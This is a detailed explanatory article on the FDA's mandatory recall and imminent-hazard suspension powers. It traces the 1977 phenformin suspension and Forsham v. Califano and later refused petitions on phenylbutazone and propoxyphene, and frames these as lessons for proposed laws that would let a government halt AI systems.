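# The FDA's mandatory recall and imminent-hazard powers, why they are rarely used, and what that implies for laws to halt AI

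## How a dangerous product is taken off the US market

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, regulates medicines, vaccines, medical devices, cosmetics, tobacco and most food in the United States. When a product already on sale turns out to be defective, contaminated or more harmful than anyone knew, the usual remedy is a recall, which means removing the product from the market or correcting it where it is.

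Companies carry out nearly all recalls without a legal order. *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counts 3,934 device recalls in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. The FDA ordered none of them. In 3,788 cases the manufacturer found the problem, in 145 the FDA found it and the manufacturer then acted, and in one the FDA made a formal request. The FDA has had the power to order device recalls since 1990 and has used it four times. *Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Response to a Raw Dairy Toxic E. coli Outbreak* (2026), by the Congressional Research Service, which does policy research for Congress, reports that the FDA has ordered one food recall, in 2018. A separate emergency power lets the health secretary suspend a drug's approval immediately. The secretary used it on the diabetes drug phenformin, and the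 decision went to court in *Forsham v. Califano* (1977).

So the FDA oversees thousands of recalls but orders almost none. The reasons matter beyond medicine, because laws letting a government halt an AI system would create similar emergency powers.

### Permission to sell, and products already sold

US law separates the right to sell a product from what happens to units already sold, and the distinction is sharpest for prescription drugs. Federal law prohibits shipping a new drug across state lines without an approved application. Withdrawing approval ends permission to ship the drug for good, after the company has received notice and an opportunity for a hearing. Suspending approval stops shipments immediately but provisionally, with the hearing afterwards. Either one makes further shipments illegal, but a recall is needed to bring back the bottles already on pharmacy shelves or in people's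 homes.

Most of these powers legally belong to the Secretary of Health and Human Services, a member of the president's cabinet, who usually acts through the FDA and its head, the Commissioner. But Congress has limited the delegation of some decisions. Only the Secretary, or an official acting as Secretary, may suspend a drug's approval. After a suspension, the FDA gives the company an expedited hearing under the Code of Federal Regulations, the collected rules of federal agencies. For food and cosmetics, nobody below the Commissioner may order a recall.

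A company that loses approval for a product has 60 days to appeal to a federal court of appeals. The court must accept the Secretary's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them, and the order stays in effect during the appeal unless the court pauses it. The appeal clause covers orders that refuse or withdraw approval but does not list suspensions.

### Voluntary, requested and mandatory recalls

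In its *Investigations Operations Manual* (2026), the FDA defines a recall as a firm's removal or correction of a marketed product that the agency considers to be in violation of the law. A correction can be a repair, adjustment, new label or inspection done without moving the product, so a hospital may keep using a recalled ventilator after a technician has fixed it. The manual calls the action a market withdrawal instead if the violation is minor or there is none, as in normal stock rotation, and a stock recovery if the product never left the firm's control. A market withdrawal is unrelated to withdrawal of approval.

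A voluntary recall is one that a firm carries out without a legal order, even if the firm is reluctant. In April 2026 Raw Farm, a California producer of unpasteurized milk and cheese, recalled some of its cheddar after first refusing to. It still disputed that it had caused an outbreak of *E. coli* infections. The Congressional Research Service classes that recall as voluntary.

In an FDA-requested recall, the agency formally asks a firm to recall a product. The recall still counts as voluntary because the firm may refuse. The FDA ordinarily makes such requests only in urgent situations where it has no power to order a recall or thinks an order inappropriate, and the Associate Commissioner for Inspections and Investigations must approve each one. GAO's five years of device data include only one such request, and it was not especially urgent. In 2022, an FDA inspection found a manufacturer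 selling diagnostic devices that the agency had never approved. The FDA asked for their removal in a warning letter that November and sent an official recall request in August 2023. The manufacturer began its recall later that month.

A mandatory recall is one that the FDA orders under a statute, with legal penalties for disobeying.

The agency also sorts recalls by danger, whoever started them. Class I is the most serious, for products with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death; GAO gives the example of blood pump catheters that pierced the wall of the heart. Class II covers temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm, as when a maker packed replacement joints in faulty bags that let the parts oxidize. In Class III harm is unlikely, as with a breathing circuit whose packaging carried the wrong expiration date. (Devices themselves also come in three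 classes, numbered the other way round, so that a Class III device is the riskiest sort.)

The definition of a Class I recall is almost word for word the legal test for ordering a device recall. A device whose recall the FDA puts in Class I would therefore generally have qualified for an order too. So the FDA's small number of device recall orders is not due to a lack of cases that meet the legal test.

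### The powers, product by product

Congress has given the FDA recall powers one type of product at a time, often years apart. In 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The FDA's Authority to Recall Products*, the agency could only request recalls of drugs, cosmetics and most food. Congress has since passed recall statutes for food and cosmetics, but not for ordinary drugs.

In the table, "serious harm" is short for the statutory phrase "serious adverse health consequences", and the "stop" is the point at which sales or shipments must end. Biologics are products such as vaccines, blood and antitoxins. Controlled substances are drugs, such as opioids, that the law restricts because people may abuse them. "Adulterated" roughly means contaminated or otherwise unfit, and "misbranded" means wrongly or incompletely labeled.

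| Product | Statute and year | Legal trigger | Who decides | Hearing before or after the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription drugs (suspension of approval only) | 21 U.S.C. 355(e); act of 1938, as amended | An "imminent hazard to the public health" | The Secretary or acting Secretary, with no delegation | After, on an expedited schedule |
| Biologics | 42 U.S.C. 262(d); act of 1944, as amended | A batch, lot or other quantity presents an "imminent or substantial hazard" | The Secretary, through the FDA | Not spelled out: the recall is immediate, but the order must follow the formal hearing rules of 5 U.S.C. 554 |
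| Medical devices | 21 U.S.C. 360h(e); 1990 | Reasonable probability of serious harm or death | The Secretary, through the FDA | After the stop, within 10 days; before any recall order |
| Food, except infant formula | 21 U.S.C. 350l; 2011 | Reasonable probability that the food is adulterated, or misbranded as to allergens, and will cause serious harm or death | The Commissioner or the Secretary, for the recall order | After the stop, within 2 days; before any recall order |
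| Infant formula | 21 U.S.C. 350a(e); 1980, amended 1986 | Formula that may lack required nutrients, or be otherwise adulterated or misbranded, presents a risk to human health | The Secretary, through the FDA | No hearing in the recall clause; the maker must recall immediately |
| Tobacco | 21 U.S.C. 387h(c); 2009 | Reasonable probability of a defect "not ordinarily contained" in tobacco products that would cause serious harm or death | The Secretary, through the FDA | After the stop, within 10 days; before any recall order |
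| Controlled substances | 21 U.S.C. 360bbb–8d; 2018 | Reasonable probability of serious harm or death | The Secretary, or an official no lower than the director of the FDA's drug center | After the stop, within 10 days; before any recall order |
| Cosmetics | 21 U.S.C. 364g; 2022 | Reasonable probability that the cosmetic is adulterated or misbranded, and will cause serious harm or death | The Commissioner or the Secretary, for the recall order | After the stop, within 10 days; before any recall order |

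Congress set out much the same sequence for devices, food, tobacco, controlled substances and cosmetics. The FDA first issues a cease-distribution order, which requires the firm to stop shipping the product and, for some products, to notify others. This order needs no prior hearing. Before the agency can order a recall, which is more expensive because the goods must be retrieved, it must offer the firm an informal hearing, a short agency hearing without the full procedure of a trial. This delays the recall order by a few days.

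The steps required before the FDA's first order vary by product. For food and cosmetics, the FDA must offer the firm a chance to stop sales and recall the product voluntarily, and may issue an order only if the firm fails to do so. This requirement partly explains the small number of food orders, since a firm that complies in time never receives one. Makers of controlled substances get a chance to consult with the agency first. The device statute has no such preliminary step, so this explanation does not apply to device orders.

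The wording also varies between "may" and "shall". Once the Secretary finds a reasonable probability that a device would cause serious harm or death, the Secretary "shall" order distribution to cease. The tobacco and biologics clauses are equally mandatory. But none of these clauses sets a deadline for making the finding, so the Secretary still has discretion over the step that triggers the duty to act.

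The law also limits how far a mandatory recall can reach. A recall order for a device or tobacco product cannot cover units that individuals already have, though those individuals must be notified. The FDA also cannot recall a device from hospitals and other user facilities if removing it would endanger health more than leaving it in use. Similarly, it cannot recall a controlled substance, or even continue a stop on its distribution, if doing so would cause more harm than the drug. By law, infant formula recalls extend only as far as the retail level.

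For some products, the government can suspend the permission to sell them as well as recall units. Certain devices need premarket approval, and the 1990 law that created the recall power also let the FDA suspend that approval temporarily. The FDA must offer a hearing before it suspends a device's approval, but under the recall statute it can stop the device's distribution first and hold the hearing afterwards. For food, the nearest thing to a license is the registration that every food facility must hold. The FDA may suspend it when food from the facility has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death (Congressional Research Service, 2014). When the Secretary suspends approval of a brand-name drug as an imminent hazard, the approvals of its generic copies are suspended too.

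### The missing power over ordinary drugs

Congress has still not given the FDA a general power to order drug recalls. The 2018 statute comes closest, but as of mid-2026 it covers only controlled substances. The FDA's 2026 manual lists the products that the agency can order a firm to recall, and ordinary drugs are not on the list. The FDA can only ask a firm to recall a blood pressure pill or an antibiotic.

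Industry lobbyists blocked a 2012 attempt to give the FDA mandatory recall authority over drugs, the trade publication Pink Sheet reported in *US FDA Would Get Mandatory Recall Authority For Drugs*. The same article covered a second attempt, an amendment that the House Appropriations Committee approved for the fiscal 2021 budget. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *FDA-Related Legislative and Regulatory Proposals and Funding Change the President's FY27 Budget* (2026), President Biden's budgets for fiscal 2024 and 2025 asked for this authority over all human and animal drugs, but President Trump's budgets for fiscal 2026 and 2027 did not.

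FDA officials have said that this gap delays recalls. Patrizia Cavazzoni, then head of the agency's drug center, discussed with a House member contaminated eye drops made in India that had blinded patients. "We cannot require a manufacturer to recall the drug promptly," Cavazzoni said, adding that the recall took quite some time while the harm continued. *FDA official laments to Congress*, an article from the Coalition for a Prosperous America, reports the exchange. The coalition campaigns for domestic producers and so has an interest in stories about foreign factories, but Cavazzoni's account of the law matches the statutes.

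The latest attempt is the *Protecting Americans from Unsafe Drugs Act of 2026*, which Representative Maxine Dexter introduced on March 18, 2026. The bill is about a page long because it mainly replaces "controlled substance" with "drug" in the 2018 statute. The House sent it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. The bill will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

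### Going to court

If the maker of an ordinary drug refuses to recall it, the FDA can still go to court, as it can for the other products it regulates. Justice Department lawyers have to bring the case, and a judge has to agree.

Seizure is a legal action against the goods, in which a court authorizes federal officers to take products that violate the law, wherever the government can find them. An injunction is a judge's order that a company or its managers stop making or shipping a product, and anyone who defies it risks punishment for contempt of court. Prosecution punishes a firm or person for a past violation with a fine or imprisonment, but does not by itself remove the product from the market.

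Many such disputes end in a consent decree, a settlement that a judge turns into a binding order. The FDA treats these decrees as one legal basis for ordering a recall, so it may order a company that has signed one to recall even a product that no recall statute covers.

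## Suspending a drug's approval: the law and the phenformin case

Section 355(e) of title 21 of the U.S. Code contains the rules for ending a drug's approval, at ordinary speed or in an emergency. It is part of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress passed as *P.L. 75–717* (1938). Congress added the emergency clause in 1962, but no Secretary used it until the phenformin case fifteen years later.

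### What section 355(e) requires

Under the ordinary route, the Secretary must withdraw a drug's approval after finding any one of five things: data show the drug is unsafe, new evidence leaves its safety unproven, substantial evidence of its effectiveness is lacking, the company failed to file patent information after a written notice, or the application contained an untrue statement of a material fact. Serious doubt about a drug's safety can therefore be enough, without proof that the drug is dangerous.

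Withdrawing approval is slow because notice and a hearing must come first, and a court may undo a withdrawal that skips them. In April 1973 the FDA withdrew approval of pellets of diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone for livestock, without holding a hearing. A federal appeals court set the order aside in an opinion reprinted in the Environmental Law Reporter (1974). The FDA then held a full hearing and issued a new decision more than six years after the first. In that decision, published in the Federal Register (1979), the government's journal of rules and notices, the agency acknowledged that its attempt to act without a hearing had failed in court.

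The emergency clause lets the Secretary suspend an approval immediately, with an expedited hearing afterwards. The Secretary must find an imminent hazard to the public health, but need not make any of the five findings for an ordinary withdrawal. The hearing takes place under the same subsection as an ordinary withdrawal, so it can lead to the approval being permanently withdrawn.

The clause does not define an imminent hazard, set a deadline for the expedited hearing or limit how long a suspension may last. The recall statutes for devices and food do set hearing deadlines. The clause also provides only that the Secretary "may" suspend an approval, so the Secretary has no duty to act even when a hazard is obvious.

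An older FDA regulation, *Delegations from the Secretary*, passed the Secretary's general functions under the act to the Commissioner, and FDA officials ran ordinary withdrawals themselves. Because the Secretary cannot delegate the power to suspend an approval in an emergency, those officials, who know the drug and hold the data, can only advise the Secretary.

Congress meant the power for rare cases. In its 1962 report, the Senate Judiciary Committee reserved it for "the exceptional case of an emergency" that the Secretary could not correct in any other way. According to the record of the Senate debate that August, the power was to be used only in extreme conditions and with great care. Some members of Congress later wanted a lower threshold. A mid-1970s House bill, *A Bill To amend the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*, would have allowed suspension where necessary to reduce a "significant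 risk" of illness, injury or lack of effective treatment. Section 355(e) still requires an imminent hazard.

### Two tests for an imminent hazard

The FDA filled part of the gap with a regulation, 21 CFR 2.5, *Imminent hazard to the public health*. Under the regulation, the evidence must show that a product or practice poses a significant threat to health, and that the situation needs immediate correction to prevent injury and should not continue during a hearing or other formal proceeding. The government may declare the hazard at any point in the chain of events leading to harm, so it does not have to wait for the first injury. In judging whether a hazard exists, the Commissioner considers the number, nature, severity and duration of the expected injuries.

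In 1977, Joseph Califano, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare (the predecessor of Health and Human Services), used a longer test for phenformin. The table lists his five criteria, as recorded in *Forsham v. Califano*, beside the closest part of the regulation.

| Califano's criterion | Nearest part of 21 CFR 2.5 |
|---|---|
| How severe a harm the drug could cause while ordinary withdrawal proceedings run | Nature, severity and duration of the expected injury |
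| How likely users are to suffer that harm in the same period | Number of injuries expected |
| The risk to current patients of losing the drug at once, given the other treatments and the steps needed to switch | None |
| How likely the ordinary proceedings are to end in withdrawal | None |
| Whether other measures could protect the public | None listed as a factor, though the situation must call for immediate correction |

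The regulation deals almost entirely with the danger of leaving a product on sale. Califano's test also covers the danger of taking it away and the chance that the government is wrong. It resembles the test judges apply to a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that holds until a case is decided, and Califano was making a similar provisional decision without a judge. In deciding whether to grant an injunction, a judge considers who is likely to win the case, what irreparable harm would occur in the meantime, how the order would harm the other side, and where the public interest lies.

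His fourth criterion ties the emergency decision to the ordinary one, because it requires the Secretary to expect that the evidence will eventually support a permanent withdrawal. A severe but poorly documented danger could therefore fail it. The evidence against phenformin was plentiful, and much of it was old.

### Phenformin before 1977

Phenformin was a pill that lowered blood sugar in adults whose diabetes did not require insulin. It let patients delay starting insulin and follow a less restrictive diet. Its most serious known risk was lactic acidosis, a buildup of lactic acid in the blood that killed about half of the patients who developed it.

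Doctors had reported the link by 1959, but *Metformin myths misunderstandings and lessons from history* notes that the report attracted little interest while the manufacturer, Ciba-Geigy, promoted the drug worldwide. Reports of cases and deaths increased in the 1970s.

Separate evidence came from the University Group Diabetes Program, a randomized trial of diabetes treatments in 1,027 patients. The investigators added phenformin in 1962, assigned 204 patients to it and stopped using it in 1971. Patients taking it had died more often than those in any other group, from all causes and from heart and circulatory disease, and the investigators found no sign that the drug prevented complications. Curtis Meinert, who was deputy director of the trial's coordinating center, recounts in *The trials and tribulations of the University Group Diabetes Program* that many diabetes specialists rejected the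 results.

In November 1970 some of those specialists formed the Committee on the Care of the Diabetic. It fought the FDA's plan to put a heart-risk warning on tolbutamide, another diabetes pill in the trial, and later the removal of phenformin. Its coordinating committee included Peter Forsham, a professor of medicine in San Francisco, and the lawyer Neil Chayet. Seven years later Forsham was the lead plaintiff in *Forsham v. Califano*, which lists Chayet as counsel for the plaintiffs.

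Ciba-Geigy's basic defense, according to the Los Angeles Times (2000), was that patients were dying of existing complications or other causes, not phenformin. This was plausible because people with diabetes often have other serious illnesses, so a death in a patient taking the drug did not by itself prove that the drug was the cause.

### From the committee's vote to the end of sales

In October 1976 the FDA's Endocrinology and Metabolism Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, unanimously recommended taking phenformin off the market. The FDA did not begin to withdraw approval then. The drug's labeling changed in January 1977, and the manufacturers argued that the new labeling would reduce cases of lactic acidosis.

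On April 22, 1977, Ralph Nader's Health Research Group, a consumer organization, petitioned Califano to suspend phenformin as an imminent hazard. A week later, Califano sent the petition to the FDA for comment. On May 6, the FDA's Bureau of Drugs began the ordinary withdrawal process, with hearings to start on October 5. The timing suggests that the petition led the agency to act sooner. Public Citizen, the group's parent organization, also credits a lawsuit it brought against the FDA.

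The FDA held a public hearing on the petition on May 13. Manufacturers, medical associations and four of the people who later sued gave evidence. The Commissioner sent Califano an analysis of the drug's risks and a set of options on June 27, and a further report on July 18.

Califano signed the suspension order on July 25. By then Norway and Canada had stopped sales of phenformin because of their own lactic acidosis cases, and Finland, Sweden, New Zealand and Australia had also reported cases. Several diabetes clinics in major American hospitals had stopped using the drug. Califano also relied on the advisory committee's vote, the Bureau of Drugs' decision to seek withdrawal and the bureau's estimate of how many patients would die. He acknowledged that the testimony on how often lactic acidosis occurred conflicted.

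The order allowed general marketing to continue for up to 90 days, until October 23, so that patients and doctors had time to change treatment. It also provided for a voluntary system of limited distribution to keep phenformin available to the few patients for whom its benefit outweighed its risk.

Changing treatment also had risks. Robinson and Leonard (1978), in *Adverse Reactions in Changing From Phenformin Therapy*, described two patients who had major reactions while switching to tolazamide, another diabetes drug. One was an 83-year-old man who had taken phenformin for four years and arrived at a Vermont emergency room four days after the change. Two cases don't establish how common such reactions were, but they show why Califano's third criterion mattered, because an abrupt stop would have put several hundred thousand people through the same switch at once.

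The ordinary proceedings continued in the meantime, and phenformin lost its approvals on November 15, 1978, according to the FDA's later list of withdrawn drugs (Federal Register, 1998). Meinert calls phenformin the "first and only" drug that a Secretary removed from the market as an imminent hazard.

### How many deaths the government expected

The Bureau of Drugs built its estimate from manufacturers' information, foreign research, studies at university medical centers and reports from individual hospitals. It concluded that between 0.25 and 4 of every 1,000 phenformin users developed lactic acidosis each year. With about half of the cases fatal, the annual death rate was:

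- Low estimate: 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 deaths per 1,000 users
- High estimate: 4 × 0.5 = 2 deaths per 1,000 users

Turning these rates into a number of deaths requires the number of users. News reports at the time of the order put it at about 385,000 in the United States. The monthly figures follow:

- Low estimate: 385,000 × 0.125 ÷ 1,000 = 48 deaths a year, or 4 a month
- High estimate: 385,000 × 2 ÷ 1,000 = 770 deaths a year, or 64 a month

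The order gives 4 to 60 deaths a month. The low figures match exactly. The high figures differ slightly, possibly because of rounding or a slightly smaller count of users. A count of 360,000 would give exactly 60.

Califano then asked how many people would die if he left the drug on sale until the ordinary proceedings ended, which he expected to take another six to twelve months. His order gives a range of 10 to 700 deaths. Twelve months at the high estimate of 60 deaths a month comes to 720, close to the top of that range, but six months at the low estimate of 4 a month comes to 24, more than twice the bottom figure. The court's opinion contains no explanation for this mismatch. The bureau may have expected use to fall sharply under the new labeling; an average of 160,000 users over six months would produce 10 deaths at the low rate.

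The high end of the estimate was sixteen times the low end, entirely because of disagreement about how often lactic acidosis occurred. If Ciba-Geigy was right that some of the patients would have died anyway, even the low figure was somewhat too high. A later estimate put the rate at 0.64 cases per 1,000 patients a year. With 385,000 users and half of the cases fatal, that is about 10 deaths a month, near the bottom of the bureau's range.

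The bureau also compared phenformin with other widely used drugs that sometimes kill people even when doctors prescribe them properly. Phenformin's death rate was 5 to 80 times higher. Both ends of that range imply a benchmark of about 25 deaths per million users a year. The comparison was probably more persuasive than the monthly death count, because a very popular drug can cause many deaths even at a low rate. Phenformin was unusually dangerous for each person who took it, even on the lowest estimate.

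None of these figures subtracts the deaths that other treatments would cause. The diabetes trial had also found more cardiovascular deaths among patients taking tolbutamide, and the FDA was trying to put a warning on the whole family of drugs that includes tolbutamide and tolazamide. Suspending phenformin therefore probably prevented fewer deaths overall than it prevented from lactic acidosis.

### The court case

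Seven diabetes specialists and six of their patients sued Califano on August 29, 1977. They asked the federal district court in Washington for a preliminary injunction to keep phenformin on sale. Judge Corcoran denied the injunction on October 21, two days before general marketing was to end, and issued his written opinion on October 25.

In ruling on the injunction, Corcoran was deciding whether the plaintiffs were likely to prove later that the suspension was "arbitrary and capricious", not whether phenformin was too dangerous to sell. A court may overturn a suspension on that ground, which means roughly that the official made a clear error of judgment or drew no rational connection between the facts and the choice. The plaintiffs chose not to argue the medical evidence at that stage and argued mainly that the hazard was not imminent.

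They first argued that "imminent" means a crisis. They cited references to emergencies and extreme conditions in the 1962 Senate report and debate, and said Califano's five criteria fitted neither those statements nor the FDA's regulation. Phenformin had been on the market for well over a decade, and nothing had suddenly changed in July 1977.

Corcoran found the criteria consistent with Congress's intent and not substantially different from the regulation. In any case, he reasoned, the regulation existed to guide the Commissioner's advice and did not necessarily bind the Secretary. Because Califano could not delegate the decision, he had more freedom in making it as well as more responsibility for it.

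The judge looked to pesticide law to interpret "imminent", because it also uses the phrase "imminent hazard". In lawsuits that the Environmental Defense Fund brought against the Environmental Protection Agency, an appeals court had ruled in 1972 and 1975 that an imminent hazard did not have to be a crisis. It was enough that there was a "substantial likelihood that serious harm will be experienced" in the time the administrative process would realistically take.

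Under this reading, whether a danger is imminent depends on how much harm it would do before the ordinary procedure ends. Phenformin was killing people at a roughly steady rate, and by suspending it Califano could prevent only the deaths that would occur before the hearings ended. If the FDA could have finished in two weeks, the case for suspension would have been much weaker, even at the same death rate. A slower ordinary process therefore makes more dangers count as imminent, and the same would be true under any AI halt power with the same wording.

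A difference in when hearings take place weakens the pesticide comparison, however. Under the U.S. Code's *Administrative review; suspension*, the agency must normally notify a pesticide's maker before suspending the product and offer an expedited hearing on whether an imminent hazard exists. It may suspend first only in an emergency. The drug clause allows any suspension to come before the hearing. The plaintiffs could fairly have argued that the drug clause resembles the pesticide law's emergency exception more than its ordinary suspension, and so requires something closer to a crisis. Corcoran's opinion does not address this difference.

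Second, they questioned how the hazard could have become imminent in July, given that much of the data had been available for years, the advisory committee had voted the previous October, and the government had let sales continue.

The judge answered that the chronology showed, at most, that experts disagreed sharply about phenformin, and that the Secretary could rationally side with one group of respectable scientists over another. The finding could also be new even though the individual reports were old, because according to the FDA, its staff had arrived at the estimate of 4 to 60 deaths a month only after an extensive re-evaluation following the May hearing.

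This answer makes good practical sense. If old evidence could never support a suspension, a government that had reacted too slowly would lose its emergency power just as it recognized the mistake, and patients would remain at risk. But the plaintiffs had a point about fairness. Acting before a hearing is justified because there is no time to hold one, and the FDA had time to at least begin one between October 1976 and July 1977. Under Corcoran's reasoning, officials who put off an ordinary hearing face no penalty for the delay when they later declare an emergency.

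The plaintiffs also objected that better labeling would have been a milder remedy and that other drugs might be just as dangerous. Corcoran accepted Califano's view that labels would not reduce use quickly enough with so many lives at stake, and he saw nothing irrational in dealing with phenformin first. The plaintiffs then argued that the 90-day delay and the limited supply were unprecedented and unlawful. Corcoran found both measures "eminently reasonable". He reasoned that any method would have been unprecedented, because no Secretary had ever used the power, and that Congress could not have meant to allow only an abrupt and total stop.

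The judge worried most about the harm to patients who would lose a drug they relied on. He weighed that harm against the lives at risk and ruled for the government.

The ruling has limits as a precedent. Corcoran was a trial judge ruling at a preliminary stage, and he assumed for the purpose of the motion that the bureau's projection was valid. He noted that the suspension would arguably be arbitrary if the plaintiffs later proved that the calculations had no foundation. He also denied the government's request for summary judgment, a final ruling without a trial, because the two sides still disagreed about important facts.

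### Was nine months fast?

The monthly estimate roughly indicates how much harm each stage allowed or prevented. The figures below assume that the number of users stayed the same, but it was probably falling, so the figures are more likely to be too high than too low.

| Stage | Length | Deaths at 4 to 60 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Committee's vote to suspension order (October 1976 to July 25, 1977) | About 9 months | 36 to 540 |
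| Suspension order to end of general marketing (July 25 to October 23, 1977) | 90 days | About 12 to 180 |
| End of general marketing to final withdrawal (October 23, 1977, to November 15, 1978) | Nearly 13 months | About 50 to 765, mostly avoided |

The suspension was faster than the ordinary route. General marketing ended five and a half months after the FDA's formal notice of May 1977, while the final withdrawal came eighteen months after it. Califano had expected the proceedings to last six to twelve months from his order, and Corcoran thought they would probably end in late 1977 at the earliest. They lasted almost sixteen months from the order. The suspension itself may have caused some of the extra time, since the FDA had less reason to hurry once most patients had stopped taking the drug.

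Changing a drug's label was no quicker. The FDA outlined its warning for tolbutamide and related drugs in 1971. Forsham's committee petitioned against the warning, sued, and in November 1972 won an injunction, which an appeals court lifted the following July. By Meinert's account, the warning reached the label thirteen years after the FDA proposed it, when many doctors had already switched to other drugs. Califano had good reason to doubt that a label change would save many phenformin patients.

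Still, a year passed between the experts' unanimous vote and the end of general sales, which is slow under a statute that includes the word "immediately". About six months of that year passed before the Health Research Group filed its petition. Neither the advisory committee nor the FDA had the power to stop sales, and nobody asked the official who could stop them at once to do so until this outside group petitioned him.

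The remaining delay before the order was 94 days. Califano himself deliberated for only seven of them, after the Commissioner's last report. The longest interval was the 45 days between the public hearing and the first FDA analysis, while the staff worked out the size of the risk. The statute did not require the hearing, but it helped the government in court. When the plaintiffs complained that the suspension had violated their right to due process, Corcoran pointed out that four of them had testified in May and three more had sent written comments.

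## Drug and vaccine emergencies since 1977

As far as the public record shows, phenformin is still the only drug whose approval a Secretary has suspended as an imminent hazard. Meinert called it the "first and only" case, but that covers only the years up to his history of the diabetes trial. The best evidence for later years is Morgan Lewis' *Vaccine Suspension* (2025), in which the law firm wrote that the FDA's proposed withdrawals had not come with a suspension until August 2025. The firm overlooked phenformin, but it would probably not have missed a recent case. The August 2025 suspension concerned a vaccine, and vaccines come under a different law. In March 2026, government lawyers described the drug power to a federal judge without citing any example of its use.

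Public Citizen's Health Research Group, whose petition led to the phenformin suspension, later asked the government to suspend at least two kinds of painkiller, and the government refused both times.

### Phenylbutazone, 1984

Phenylbutazone and its close relative oxyphenbutazone were arthritis drugs, both nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs) like ibuprofen. In rare cases they killed patients by causing aplastic anemia, in which the bone marrow stops producing enough blood cells, or agranulocytosis, a severe shortage of the white cells that fight infection. The Health Research Group petitioned for an imminent-hazard ban in January 1984, and the FDA held a public hearing on January 31. Margaret Heckler, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, refused the petition on August 7. Pink Sheet's *Phenylbutazone/Oxyphenbutazone Labeling Revisions Requested by Heckler* gives her reasons.

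The petitioners estimated 25.3 deaths per million users from the two blood disorders, relying on a study by a researcher named Inman in England in 1974 and 1975. The FDA looked at five studies and agreed that Inman's data were the best, but it lowered the estimate to 16 deaths per million after adjusting for differences between the English population of the 1970s and the American population of 1984. The agency thought the real rate was probably lower still, because Americans seemed to take the drugs for shorter periods and the risk rose with long use. Inman's data were not detailed enough to adjust for length of use.

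Heckler compared this rate with figures from the phenformin decision. The table adds the rate in Califano's order, as recorded in *Forsham v. Califano*.

| Drug | Cause of death | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Phenylbutazone and oxyphenbutazone (FDA) | Two blood disorders | 16 per million users |
| Phenylbutazone and oxyphenbutazone (petitioners) | Two blood disorders | 25.3 per million users |
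| Penicillin | Severe allergic reaction | 20 per million |
| Oral contraceptives | Blood clots | 10 to 30 per million patient-years |
| Phenformin, as Heckler quoted it in 1984 | Lactic acidosis | 60 to 1,000 per million users |
| Phenformin, in the 1977 order | Lactic acidosis | 125 to 2,000 per million users a year |

Califano had used penicillin, oral contraceptives and several other common drugs as benchmarks. Heckler concluded that phenylbutazone's death rate was in the same range as the rates for those drugs and below the range Califano had found unacceptable. The statute does not specify death rates, so Califano's one decision had become the working standard for the next.

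The two phenformin ranges do not match. Heckler's figures are about half of those in Califano's order at both ends. Neither the court's opinion nor the Pink Sheet article explains the difference. Because the ratio is so regular, a step in the arithmetic is a more likely cause than new data. Heckler's staff may have counted deaths over six months, the shorter of Califano's two estimates of how long the ordinary proceedings would last:

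- Low estimate: 125 ÷ 2 = 62.5 deaths per million users
- High estimate: 2,000 ÷ 2 = 1,000 deaths per million users

They may also have mistaken the order's death rate for its case rate and halved it again, since about half of all cases were fatal. An error or a choice would give the same numbers. The yearly figures fit the rest of the 1977 order better. They put the order's implied benchmark at about 25 deaths per million, close to the figures for penicillin and oral contraceptives, while Heckler's range would put it at about 12.

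Despite the discrepancy, the quoted death rates are lower for phenylbutazone than for phenformin. Phenylbutazone's 16 deaths per million are about a quarter of Heckler's lowest figure for phenformin and an eighth of Califano's. The petitioners' figure for phenylbutazone, 25.3, is also below both.

But the rates may not be comparable. Phenformin's is a yearly rate for a drug that people took continuously, while phenylbutazone's is a rate per user, and many users took it only for a while. If, for illustration, the average course lasted three months, 16 deaths per million users would be 64 per million years of use, just above the bottom of Heckler's phenformin range and well below Califano's. The conversion is rough because the risk grew with longer use, but it shows that Heckler's conclusion was less secure than comparing 16 with 60 suggests.

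A benchmark death rate also ignores a drug's benefits. Penicillin cures infections that can kill, so 20 deaths per million may be acceptable for it but not for an arthritis pill with safer substitutes. The FDA partly addressed this by comparing the two drugs with other NSAIDs. The two drugs ranked relatively high for fatal reactions per million prescriptions and in five of the six body systems the agency studied. They ranked first only for blood reactions, and their overall death rates were not clearly different from those of the other NSAIDs.

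Heckler chose new labels instead. FDA staff recommended immediately changing the labels to tell doctors to prescribe the drugs only after safer NSAIDs had failed, and to identify older women as being at particular risk. The staff also wanted manufacturers to enlist the American Medical Association and the Arthritis Foundation to help alert doctors. They left open seeking removal later if inappropriate use continued. Califano had rejected new labels for phenformin because they would work too slowly, but when a drug's death rate is much lower, fewer people die while a slow remedy takes effect.

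Other countries went further. Norway banned both drugs. Britain withdrew oxyphenbutazone's license in 1984 and the next year limited phenylbutazone to hospital treatment of ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine, according to *Phenylbutazone (Bute, PBZ, EPZ)*, a history of the drug in people and horses. Califano had cited foreign bans as a reason to suspend phenformin, but Heckler said that foreign regulators applied their own legal standards and that she had to apply the American one.

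Ciba-Geigy, which had also made phenformin, called a meeting in London in February 1985 to debate what to do about the two drugs. Its representative argued that removing them would deprive patients of medicines they used and only shift the risk to rival products, which were not necessarily better. Andrew Herxheimer, editor of the *Drug and Therapeutics Bulletin*, replied that both drugs had been obsolete for at least 20 years. The company decided to recommend phenylbutazone as a second choice, much as the FDA had.

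### Propoxyphene, 1978 to 2010

Propoxyphene was an opioid painkiller best known as Darvon and Darvocet. In November 1978, the Health Research Group asked the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare to ban it as an imminent hazard or, failing that, to restrict it more tightly. The government rejected both requests, according to Public Citizen's *Excerpts from the chronology of U.S. FDA inaction on Propoxyphene* (2010).

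The main worry about propoxyphene was overdose. British regulators announced a phased withdrawal in January 2005 because a small multiple of the normal dose could kill and the evidence that the drug worked was poor. They could not identify any group of patients for whom the benefit might exceed the risk. Public Citizen also pointed to a study of nursing homes, in which residents taking propoxyphene were almost 2.4 times as likely to need hospital or emergency care or to die. Frail residents may have been more likely to receive the drug, so it may not account for all of that difference.

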